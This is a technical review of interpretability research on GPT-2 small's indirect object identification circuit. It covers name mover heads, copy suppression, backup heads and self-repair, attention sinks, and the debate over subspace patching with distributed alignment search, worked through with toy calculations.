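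Newer work applies the same expansion without attributes chosen by people. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the attention score as a sum over pairs of autoencoder features, plus terms from the biases. Each pair contributes a fixed strength, which depends only on the weights, multiplied by the activations of the two features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses pairs of weight components instead, which lets researchers display the attention scores due to any chosen set of pairs. Researchers could use either approach to look for place information in the keys without assuming that it is there.

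### What edits and autoencoders add

Makelov and colleagues also edited the vectors. To change the order in a key, for example, they subtracted the vector for one order and added the vector for the other. They then compared the model's prediction with its prediction when they inserted the real vectors from a prompt with the new order. The two predictions matched more than 80% of the time across the parts of the circuit they tested.

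For the name movers, however, the researchers edited the queries and keys together. With both edits, the order term becomes $(-e) \cdot (-d)/8$, which equals its original value, so the model should still answer "Mary", as they predicted. But the model would also answer "Mary" if the keys contained no place information and the head did not use the order part of its query. Editing the keys alone would distinguish the two cases.

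Makelov and colleagues' sparse autoencoders give a rougher picture that doesn't depend on the averages. The researchers compared when each feature was active with when each of a list of possible descriptions held, such as "the current token is Mary", "the current token is the first name" and "the current token is Mary and comes first". They scored each match by $F_1$, which combines how often the description holds when the feature is active with how often the feature is active when the description holds. The features in the name movers' keys mostly matched a position, or a position combined with a name, while those in the values mostly matched names.

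Counts of such features are a poor measure of how much of each kind of information a key contains. In the queries of head 10.0, Makelov and colleagues found that their autoencoders split the order attribute, which has only two values, into ten or more features with no clear meaning. The autoencoders also produced features for very few S names, never more than 22 across a wide range of settings, although the names were present and affected the output. The IO names had slightly longer vectors, and when the researchers shrank these, more S features appeared. If the same distortions occur in the keys, place could look more prominent than it is, and some name information could go unnoticed.

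### A toy example

A small calculation with invented scores shows what each part of the key contributes. The scores are chosen so that the attention to "Mary" is near 0.59, the average Wang and colleagues measured for the name movers, and position counts 2.3 times as much as name, as in their linear formula.

Take the IO-first prompt. The query at END steers attention away from the second name and away from "John".

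- Each early name starts with a score of 2.
- The place part of the key adds 0.8 at the first name and subtracts 0.8 at the second.
- The name part subtracts 0.7 at "John" and nothing at "Mary".
- All other tokens together contribute 10 to the denominator of the softmax.

"Mary" then has a score of 2.8 and the first "John" has 0.5. The attention to "Mary" is

$$\frac{e^{2.8}}{e^{2.8} + e^{0.5} + 10} = \frac{16.4}{28.1} \approx 0.59$$

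The table repeats the calculation with parts of the keys removed. The query is the same in every row.

| What the keys contain | Score of Mary | Score of John | Attention to Mary | Attention to John | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and place | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Place only | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Name only | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

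If the keys contain neither, even a query with a lot of information has no effect on the choice. Without position information, two thirds of the difference disappears.

The example also shows how a p_ABC patch can mislead. Replacing Mary's key with Alice's changes nothing, because the query penalizes neither name. Replacing John's key with Bob's removes the penalty of 0.7, which gives the "place only" row. Patching both keys therefore lowers the difference by only a sixth, and a researcher might conclude that the keys hardly matter.

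### Swapping keys, values or both

The obvious experiment is to swap the two names' keys, values, or both inside a name mover while leaving its query alone. If only the keys are swapped, the position of "John" gets the high score and the head copies "John". If only the values are swapped, the head still attends to the position of "Mary", which now holds John's value, so it copies "John" again. Swapping both should make the head copy "Mary".

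These predictions are correct, but they would hold in any model of this type. The head's output is

$$h = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j / 8}\, v_j W_O}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j / 8}}$$

which depends on which key goes with which value, but not on the order of the pairs. Swapping both vectors only reorders two terms of a sum, so the output can't change at all. Swapping either one alone re-pairs the same keys and values in the same way, so the two single swaps must give identical outputs. Anyone who has recorded the head's attention pattern and values can calculate the result without running the experiment.

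The argument extends to the whole network. Swapping the two names' keys and values in every head of every layer would not change any later token's vectors. In GPT-2, a token's position affects later tokens only through the contents of the residual stream at that token.

An informative experiment has to swap only part of the key. In the toy example, swapping just the place parts gives Mary a score of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and John a score of 2 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 2.1.

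| Swapped between the two names | Weight on Mary's value | Weight on John's value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Whole keys | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.53 |
| Whole values | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.53 |
| Keys and values | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Place parts of the keys | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.23 |
| Name parts of the keys | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The last two rows depend on the mechanism. If place matters more than name, exchanging the place parts reverses the head's preference and exchanging the name parts only weakens it. If name matters more, it's the other way round. If the keys contain no place information, exchanging the place parts does nothing.

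### The nearest published experiments

None of the IOI studies discussed so far swaps only the keys of the early names. The other IOI experiments that come close either treat each name mover as a unit or test several connections at once.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) runs each IOI template twice, with the two names exchanged, and swaps the activations of heads 9.6 and 9.9 together between the two runs. It tests seven strengths, from 0.25 to 4 times a full swap, with 300 pairs of prompts at each. The names are exchanged in every slot, so the repeated name has the same position in both runs and the swap doesn't vary position. *Input swap graphs* also exchanges activations between inputs and recovers known facts about the IOI heads, but it aims to identify a head's role, not what its keys contain.

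*Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* describes a test of the published circuit by causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter. The test treated queries, keys and values as separate connections. The scrubbed model kept only 50% of the logit difference on average, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points, so the circuit diagram leaves out much. This figure is for the whole diagram, so the missing half could come from any of its connections. Another version of the hypothesis connected the name movers' keys and values to the output of the layer-0 MLP at the two early names.

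The closest match comes from a different task. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B on prompts that list nine objects and their boxes, such as "the jam is in box Z", then ask which box holds one of them. Earlier work suggested that models find the right box both by the object's place in the list and by the word for the object. Lee and colleagues looked for both kinds of information in the keys at the box labels.

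The directions that carry place information in a key come from the difference between how queries vary together with the keys of boxes in the matching place and how they vary together with the keys of boxes in other places. The word directions come from a similar comparison, using prompts that ask about a different object. Place usually took up two or three dimensions and the word nine or ten.

They then exchanged only these components between the key of the correct box and the key of another box. With $P$ the projection onto the chosen directions,

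$$\tilde{k}_1 = k_1 + P(k_2 - k_1) \qquad \tilde{k}_2 = k_2 + P(k_1 - k_2)$$

This is the partial swap from the toy example. Over 1,000 test prompts, exchanging either component moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging the same number of random directions had a negligible effect. So in these models the keys contain both a place and a word, and the heads use both. Lee and colleagues measured attention, not the final answer, and their queries increase attention to an item, whereas the IOI query mainly reduces attention to one. Their result shows that attention heads can use both place and word, but this still needs to be tested in GPT-2 small's name movers.

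*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) came closer to a joint swap, and it did measure answers. Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-30B short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model marks each person and the matching country with the same abstract tag, and finds the answer by matching tags. Using 500 samples, they estimated the average difference in the residual stream between the second person and the first, in all layers, and did the same for the countries. Adding this difference at the first token and subtracting it at the second exchanges the tags but leaves the names in place.

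Swapping only the people's tags cut accuracy from at least 99% to at most 1%, because the model gave the other person's city. Swapping only the countries' tags cut it to at most 3%. Swapping both brought it back to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had no effect. Unlike the result of swapping whole keys and values, this recovery isn't guaranteed by the attention formula, and it supports the idea that the model matches one tag with another.

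Feng and Steinhardt also found that these tags aren't positions in the text. LLaMA uses rotary embeddings, so they could change a token's apparent position without changing its content. The answers hardly changed when they moved the two people past each other. A model can evidently create the labels "first" and "second" and store them at a token. That fits the evidence on GPT-2's name movers, although Feng and Steinhardt saw the mechanism clearly only in larger models. Their swaps also changed everything that later heads read from the residual stream, so the results can't show whether the tags act through keys, values or queries.

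### A test with real keys

For IOI, researchers could swap the position parts of the two names' keys without finding any special directions. In the run on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary's key contains her name and the second position, and John's key contains his name and the first position. Researchers could copy both keys into the run on the original prompt, matching them by name and leaving the queries and values unchanged. Each copied key would then be one that the model produces for that name.

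If the keys depend only on the name, nothing will change. If position matters as much as the linear formula suggests, the name movers should attend to "John" instead. The attention of heads 9.6 and 9.9 would be the clearest measure, because changing what they write at END also changes head 10.0's query, and the backup heads may mask part of the effect on the output.

The second name's key may also contain some information about the first name. Taking Mary's key from "When Alice and Mary went to the store" instead would keep Mary in second place but change the name before it. If the result stays the same, it must come from Mary's position, not from the name before it.

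## What the values of the early names carry to the output

Once a name mover attends to "Mary", it adds its value vector there, scaled by the attention weight and passed through the output matrix $W_O$, to the residual stream at END. Up to the scaling by the final normalisation, the head's direct contribution to the logit difference is

$$\sum_j A_{\text{END},j}\; c_j, \qquad c_j = v_j W_O \cdot (u_{\text{IO}} - u_{\text{S}})$$

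If the head copies names, $c_j$ is positive at "Mary" and negative at both mentions of "John". Suppose it copies both names with the same strength $c$ and the other tokens contribute nothing. The sum is then

$$c\,\big(A_{\text{END},\text{IO}} - A_{\text{END},\text{S1}} - A_{\text{END},\text{S2}}\big)$$

The values supply the names, and the attention weights determine which one contributes more to the output. Like the key, the value at "Mary" can't indicate that Mary is the answer.

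### Do the name movers copy?

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the IO name. This doesn't show what they write to the output, so Wang and colleagues measured, over 500 samples, how far each head's output pointed along a name's column of the unembedding matrix. They compared this with the head's attention to that name, adding the attention to S1 and S2 for the repeated name. The correlation was above 0.81.

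A head could pass this test without copying a particular name. If it wrote "some name comes next" whenever it attended to a name, it would raise the scores of all names, including Mary's. The copy score is stricter:

1. Take the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head gave that token all its attention.
3. Multiply by the unembedding matrix, apply the final layer normalisation, and check whether the name is among the five highest-scoring vocabulary entries.

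Each of the three name movers had the right name in its top five outputs in over 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. A head that conveyed only that the token was a name, and not which one, would do this about 5% of the time with 100 possible names.

The copy score leaves out what layers 1 to 8 add to the stream at "Mary" before head 9.9 reads it. It also omits the normalisation at the head's input. Dividing a vector by its length can't change the order of the scores, but the centring and the learned adjustment might. In a real run, the final normalisation acts on the whole stream at END rather than on one head's output.

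The correlation test does include all of this, because it uses outputs from complete runs. Each test makes up for the other's main weakness, so the case for copying is strong, although neither test changes a value and reruns the model. An experiment could do so by replacing only the value at "Mary" with one computed for "Alice", which should make the head raise the logit for "Alice".

The copy score measures copying only for names. But Wang and colleagues found that most of the name movers also write towards the next token on repeated sequences of random tokens, so their copying probably isn't restricted to names.

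### What the first MLP does to a name

The copy score starts after the first MLP because only that MLP had a large effect when Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLPs one at a time. Without it, the logit difference changed sign and the model preferred "John".

Later heads probably don't read a word from its original embedding. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) subtracted that embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream immediately after the first MLP. The model's average loss on 3,000 documents, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers evidently don't need the original embedding. They call the first MLP's output for a token its "effective embedding".

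This knockout replaces the MLP's output at "Mary" with an average over many names, so later heads can still detect a name there but lose most of the information about which one. The knockout does the same at S1 and S2, where it also affects heads that compare the two mentions. The change of sign therefore can't be attributed to the name movers' values alone.

This result needs further explanation. If the later heads simply lost track of the names, the logit difference should fall to about zero, so something must still favour "John". This may be the original embedding of "John", which occurs twice and is left in place by the knockout, but this is only a guess.

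The effective embedding captures only part of what later heads read. McDougall and colleagues reduced the key input of head 10.7 to this one direction, using web text on which the head matters most. The head's attention to the important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. This result concerns keys, but the later layers may also add something useful to the values.

### Heads that subtract the name they read

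The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary", but they lower its score. Their copy score is 98% when the sign of the OV matrix is reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident because a confident wrong answer produces a high loss in training.

McDougall and colleagues found a more general role for head 10.7, which they call copy suppression. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the right word, "war", more likely. In the IOI task the copied word is the correct answer, so the same behaviour lowers the correct answer's score.

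They tested both halves of this account in the weights:

- **What the head writes.** They simulated the head attending to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "that".
- **Where it attends.** They used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token, and the effective embeddings of all tokens as keys. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the same token. For the name movers, the corresponding median rank was 561 at best, so they don't find a name by matching a prediction.

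To measure how much of head 10.7's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues kept only the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From that output, they kept only the part that lowered those tokens' scores. On ordinary web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output distribution.

That figure depends on the measure. The same procedure preserved only 45% of the effect when measured by the size of the changes in loss on individual tokens. A stricter version, which recomputed the attention from the predicted token's direction alone, preserved 25% of the effect on the output distribution. Including related words and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61%. Copy suppression describes the head's behavior well, but the head's query contains more than a list of predicted words.

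On IOI prompts, the prediction that head 10.7 detects comes from the name movers. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with the name movers' output on three-name prompts. The gap between attention to IO and attention to S1 shrank to 0.08 in head 10.7 and 0.0006 in head 11.10. So the relayed signal about the repeated name reaches the negative heads mostly through the name movers. The negative heads attend to the position whose key matches the name that the name movers have written at END.

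The match relies on more than the output direction for "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' contribution to head 10.7's query into that direction and everything perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part mattered slightly more. They don't know what it represents.

### What happens when the name movers are removed

Removing the three heads that write the answer reduces the logit difference by only 5%. After the removal, Wang and colleagues searched again for heads with a direct effect on the output and found eight that had taken over, which are called backup name movers. The count is somewhat arbitrary because they included every unclassified head with an effect above 2%.

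Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal of the name movers, replacing their outputs with zeros instead of averages. The logit difference dropped from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check whether this increase mattered, they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each group separately.

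The negative heads compensate too. With no "Mary" at END to suppress, they stop lowering her score. McDougall and colleagues compared how each group responds to a name that the name movers have copied:

| Group | Attention to a copied name | Effect of attending to it | Result when the name movers are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name movers | More | Lowers its score | They lower "Mary" less |
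| Backup name movers | Less | Raises its score | They raise "Mary" more |

They found this pattern in the weights by tracing 141 names from the name movers' output matrices into the query and key weights of later heads. The pattern also fits Makelov and colleagues' finding that head 10.0 attends less to "Mary" once heads 9.6 and 9.9 have written that name. Head 10.0 is classified as a name mover, but in this respect it behaves like a backup.

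It is less clear how much of the compensation comes from each group. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of it to the two negative heads, based on changes in the heads' direct contributions. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) suggests a larger share. In its experiments, replacing the negative heads' outputs with averages moved the logit difference 2.270 towards the IO name. Replacing the name movers' outputs as well lowered the logit difference by 2.134, leaving it 0.136 above its original value. That drop is far larger than the ones Wang and colleagues and Gong and colleagues found when they removed the name movers but left the negative heads in place. The studies used different prompts and measures, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

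### Do backups switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a spare part that sits idle until something breaks. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues against this picture. Its authors used their graded swap of heads 9.6 and 9.9, between prompts with the two names exchanged, to see how later heads respond. They wrote a later head's contribution to the answer as

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 halfway and −1 after a full exchange. A head that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a rise. A head that always opposes the name movers in proportion to their output would give a straight line with a negative slope $\gamma$.

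Of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11, seven followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, more than twice the slopes of the other nine combined. Head 11.10 didn't fit a line at first because it responds largely to 10.7. When the researchers shifted 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10 also gave a nearly straight line. This suggests that removing a name mover mostly weakens opposition that was already present. The results of Gong and colleagues partly agree, since their backup heads contributed 0.57 before anything was removed.

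But heads 10.1 and 10.6, two of the backups that most resemble name movers, hardly responded. The method may be poorly suited to them, because halfway through the exchange the name movers' output blends "Mary" and "John", so names are still present at END. A backup that responds to the absence of any copied name would react to a deletion but not to this blend. Testing the same heads with both interventions would show whether that explains the difference.

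The origin of the compensation is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might favor spare capacity. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without it.

### Why removing one head at a time misleads

Compensation distorts single-head tests. When a researcher removes a name mover, other heads make up for its loss, so it looks less important than it is. A backup looks irrelevant when removed because the name movers are still active.

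The first distortion also affects ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared the change in the correct word's logit with the change in the head's own direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have restored 0.3, an effect called self-repair. In experiments on several model families, self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

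Something similar happens in the IOI circuit. With everything outside the circuit held at its average, removing heads 9.9 and 10.0 left a logit difference of 1.91. Removing 9.6 as well raised it to 2.11. Head 9.6 directly raises the logit for "Mary", but this result makes it look as if the head harms the task.

Some of this repair involves no other head. The final normalisation divides the stream by its size, so if removing a head makes the stream smaller, everything left in it has a larger effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair. But it isn't the main reason the IOI backup heads respond, since they kept about 80% of their increase in importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed.

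The second distortion is harder to fix with better measurements of the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that the usual single-head measures can fail to distinguish a completely idle backup from an irrelevant head. They instead measure each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then rank heads by the increase. They scored each ranking by the chance that it places a documented backup above a head that isn't one, which is 0.5 for a random order. Ordinary single-head removal scored 0.603, and their method scored 0.941. When they replaced the name movers in this test with three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the increase is specific to losing the name movers.

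To use this method, researchers must already know which heads to remove. They had that list for IOI, but in a new task they would have to find the main heads by other means, such as measuring each head's direct contribution to the logits, before looking for the backups.

### Attention that goes to no name

The name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the IO name, which leaves 0.41 for all other tokens. Much of that probably goes to the first token, whose attention scores the query bias raises in most of GPT-2's layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced this effect, known as an attention sink, to the first token's position vector. The first MLP turns that vector into one with a few extremely large entries, and the key weights turn those entries into a key that lines up with the query bias. The table gives the average attention to the first token after some of their interventions.

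| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Delete the first word's embedding | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 0.017 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Delete the key weights for the three largest entries | 0.367 |
| Delete the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 |

"When" attracts attention because it comes first, and the word itself hardly matters. All 15 IOI templates begin with a word other than a name. A prompt that opened with "Mary" would put that name in the position that attracts attention.

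Ran-Milo and colleagues studied attention weights, not the values at the first token. For the choice between the two names, the formula settles most of the matter anyway. The value at "When" is computed before any name appears, so it is the same whichever names follow. Its contribution to the logit difference is

$$A_{\text{END},0}\; v_0 W_O \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

Swapping the two names throughout the prompt reverses the sign of the bracket and leaves $v_0$ unchanged. If the attention weight is also the same in both prompts, the two contributions cancel, so attention to "When" can't help the model choose between the names on average. It only reduces how strongly the head writes either name.

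The sink also bears on whether the relayed signal steers attention away from "John" or towards "Mary". Lowering John's score frees some attention, but the softmax shares it among all remaining tokens in proportion to what they already have, and "When" gets its part. When Zhang and Nanda disrupted S2 with noise, the name movers gave 0.26 of their attention to IO and 0.21 to S1. If the signal then removed all attention from S1 and did nothing else, IO would rise to only

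$$\frac{0.26}{1 - 0.21} \approx 0.33$$

On clean prompts, "Mary" receives an attention weight of 0.58. The query must therefore also raise the score of "Mary" relative to the sink and the other tokens. This calculation uses averages, and noise at S2 may disturb more than the signal about repetition. Still, it suggests that avoiding "John" can't account for all of the attention "Mary" receives.

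## Patching a single direction, and when it misleads

Patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from a prompt with the early names swapped can reverse GPT-2 small's answer. But these outputs are whole vectors that also encode the repeated name and much else. A more specific hypothesis is that a single direction in the residual stream at END encodes the order of the names, with IO-first prompts towards one end and S-first prompts towards the other. This is plausible because one number is enough to represent two possible orders. Testing it requires replacing only the part of the vector that lies along that direction.

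### Replacing one component of a vector

Let $a_B$ be a vector in the run on prompt B, $a_A$ the matching vector from prompt A, and $v$ a direction of length one. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$a_B' = a_B + \big((a_A - a_B) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

The patched vector has A's component along $v$ and B's components in every direction perpendicular to $v$. To patch several mutually perpendicular directions at once, researchers replace B's component along each one with A's.

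Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds $v$ by training it while the model's weights stay fixed.

1. Start with a random $v$ and choose a pair of prompts, A and B.
2. Work out which name the model should predict if it had A's order and everything else from B. Suppose B has the names Mary, John, John and A has Alice, Bob, Alice. The repeated name comes first in A, so the model should now avoid B's first name, "Mary", and predict "John".
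3. Patch along $v$ and measure how strongly the model prefers that name.
4. Adjust $v$ by gradient descent to strengthen the preference, keep its length at one, and repeat with other pairs.

This procedure rewards any direction that produces the right output. It doesn't check how the direction does so.

### Two learned directions

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used DAS to look for directions that encode the order of the names. They trained one direction in the residual stream at END after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and another inside the layer-8 MLP at END. This MLP expands the stream's 768 numbers into 3,072 activations, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ to get back to 768. It also lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues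 had found no significant role for it.

Makelov and colleagues trained the directions on several hundred pairs of prompts. In half of the pairs, prompts A and B had the same two names, and in the other half all four names were different. They tested the directions on new names, objects and places, and on a template not used in training. The test pairs differed only in the order of the early names.

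They also computed a direction without training it on the model's answers. For each name mover, they took the gradient of the difference between its attention scores for the first and the second name, with respect to the stream at END. Then they averaged over prompts and heads. Ignoring layer normalisation, the gradient for one head on one prompt is

$$\frac{1}{8}\,(k_{\text{first}} - k_{\text{second}})\, W_Q^{\top}$$

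The table gives the average reduction in the logit difference, as a share of its original value. A reduction above 100% means that the repeated name has the higher logit on average. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the repeated name became the model's top prediction.

| What the patch replaced at END | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
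| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| – only the part the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| – only the part they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction in the stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| All activations of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| – only the part $W_{\text{out}}$ reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| – only the part $W_{\text{out}}$ ignores | 0% | 0.0% |

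The results for the stream fit the earlier ones. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads from prompts with the early names swapped, the logit difference fell by 128%. Patching the whole stream reduced it by 123.6%, though on different prompts.

Patching along the gradient direction reversed the model's average preference, which is good evidence that the name movers' keys contain place information and that the queries use it. If the keys contained only names, the average of $k_{\text{first}} - k_{\text{second}}$ would be mostly noise, and the patch should have done little. With these templates, we again can't tell which meaning of "place" applies.

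### How a patch can create its own effect

The MLP results look contradictory. Replacing all 3,072 activations slightly raised the logit difference, but replacing only their component along one direction cut it by almost half. If the layer normally supplied the order of the names, the full replacement should have transferred that order too.

This happens because $W_{\text{out}}$ maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, have no effect on its output. Activations can differ between IO-first and S-first prompts along those dimensions without affecting anything downstream. Let $n$ be a direction along which they differ in this way, with $n W_{\text{out}} = 0$. Let $d$ be a perpendicular direction along which changes would affect the output, but the activations hardly differ between the two orders. Makelov and colleagues call $n$ causally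 disconnected and $d$ dormant.

Now patch along a mixture of the two, $v = n\cos\alpha + d\sin\alpha$. Because the two prompts differ along $n$ but not along $d$,

$$(a_A - a_B) \cdot v = \Delta \cos\alpha, \qquad \Delta = (a_A - a_B) \cdot n$$

The patch adds this amount of $v$ to the activations. $W_{\text{out}}$ discards the $n$ part of what was added and keeps the $d$ part, so the MLP's output changes by

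$$\Delta \cos\alpha \sin\alpha \; d\, W_{\text{out}}$$

The difference along $n$ determines the size of the change, and $d$ determines what the change does. Neither direction has this effect alone. The product $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$ is largest at 45 degrees, so training for the strongest effect should produce an equal mixture of the two. The direction DAS learned in the MLP is close to this mixture, with a length of about 0.65 in the ignored dimensions and 0.75 in the others.

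An example with two activations shows the same thing in numbers. Suppose later layers ignore the first activation and read only the second. IO-first prompts give $(3, 0)$ and S-first prompts give $(-3, 0)$, so later layers read 0 in both cases. Patch from an IO-first prompt into an S-first prompt along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

- The component along $v$ is $3/\sqrt{2}$ in the first prompt and $-3/\sqrt{2}$ in the second, a difference of $6/\sqrt{2}$.
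- Adding $6/\sqrt{2}$ times $v$ means adding $(3, 3)$.
- The patched vector is $(-3, 0) + (3, 3) = (0, 3)$.

Later layers now read 3, a value that neither prompt produces. Patching the other way gives −3, so the effect changes sign with the order of the names, as it would if $v$ really carried that information. Replacing both activations gives $(3, 0)$, and later layers read 0 as usual.

The same network can also be described as having two channels, the first being the component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the second the component along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both vary with the order of the names, and later layers read the first minus the second, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. In ordinary runs the two are equal, so they cancel. The patch changes only one, so they no longer cancel. Both descriptions give the same numbers, and much of the later dispute is about which to prefer.

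### Telling the cases apart

One check is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't influence later components. In the MLP, this reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. This check has no exact equivalent in the residual stream, because every direction there affects some later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore used the query matrices of the three name movers, which together read 192 of the 768 dimensions. About 91% of the learned direction's length lies in those dimensions, compared with about half for a random vector. Removing the rest of the direction preserved most of the effect.

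Patching the learned direction in the stream may still overstate the effect a little, since it had a larger effect than replacing the whole stream. The same can happen in the two-activation example. If the prompts give $(3, 2)$ and $(-3, -2)$, replacing the whole vector makes later layers read 2, but patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ makes them read 3. Removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore brings the reading back to 2. In GPT-2, removing this part lowered the effect from 140.7% to 127.5%, close to the 123.6% for the whole stream.

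A second check is to find which components write to the direction in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues took the dot product of the learned stream direction with the output of every head and MLP at END. Only the S-inhibition heads' values differed between the two orders. The MLP writes strongly to the same direction only after the patch. This check is particularly useful because it requires no intervention and wasn't part of the training.

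They also tested an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had the usual size. To avoid damaging the model, they kept the real MLP's output and added only the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction there too, with a stronger effect than the one in the real MLP. A layer of random weights can't have learned to relay the order of names, so its position between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it is enough for DAS to find such a direction.

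This suggests the problem is common. If an MLP lies between two such groups of heads, its input already contains the signal, and some trace of it usually survives in the ignored dimensions. $W_{\text{out}}$ can also write in any direction of the stream, so a suitable $d$ always exists. Using more directions doesn't help. With 100 learned directions instead of one, the effect in the MLP rose to 62%, but it fell to 17% when the researchers patched the ignored and readable parts separately. In the stream, the effect was still about 200% after the same separation.

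### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations will almost always vary in dimensions that the next matrix ignores, so even a good direction will overlap with those dimensions. They see this overlap as a fact about how networks represent things, and think a method like DAS ought to find it.

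The main argument uses a toy network from the original paper. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The obvious direction for the signal is the third value, $(0, 0, 1)$. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one. When $x$ is 1, patching either direction from a run with $x = 5$ changes the output to 5.

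Wu and colleagues then apply the removal check to the obvious direction, $(0, 0, 1)$. The output depends only on the component along $(0, 2, 1)$, so this direction has an ignored part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the remainder alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. The direction that Makelov and colleagues had presented as sound therefore fails the check.

This result depends on the length of the remainder, which is 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder to length one. Rescaling removes the loss, although they expect it to make the loss even larger. Patching along $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ turns the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, and the output is $3.2 + 1.8 = 5$.

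But the rescaled check also passes the mixed direction, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, the mixed direction gives 2.6, so the obvious direction fails the check by more than the mixed one does. With or without rescaling, the removal check can't identify the sound direction in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where $W_{\text{out}}$ has 768 outputs and the readable part of a direction isn't fixed in advance. Still, Wu and colleagues are right that failing this check alone doesn't show that a direction is spurious. Replacing the whole layer gives stronger evidence. Doing so changes the output to 5 in the toy network, but doesn't transfer the order at all in GPT-2's layer-8 MLP.

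### Which measure to use

Wu and colleagues also object to using the logit difference as a measure. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model's prediction stays the same. They prefer interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how often the patched model gives the expected answer. The MLP direction scores 4.2% on this measure, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

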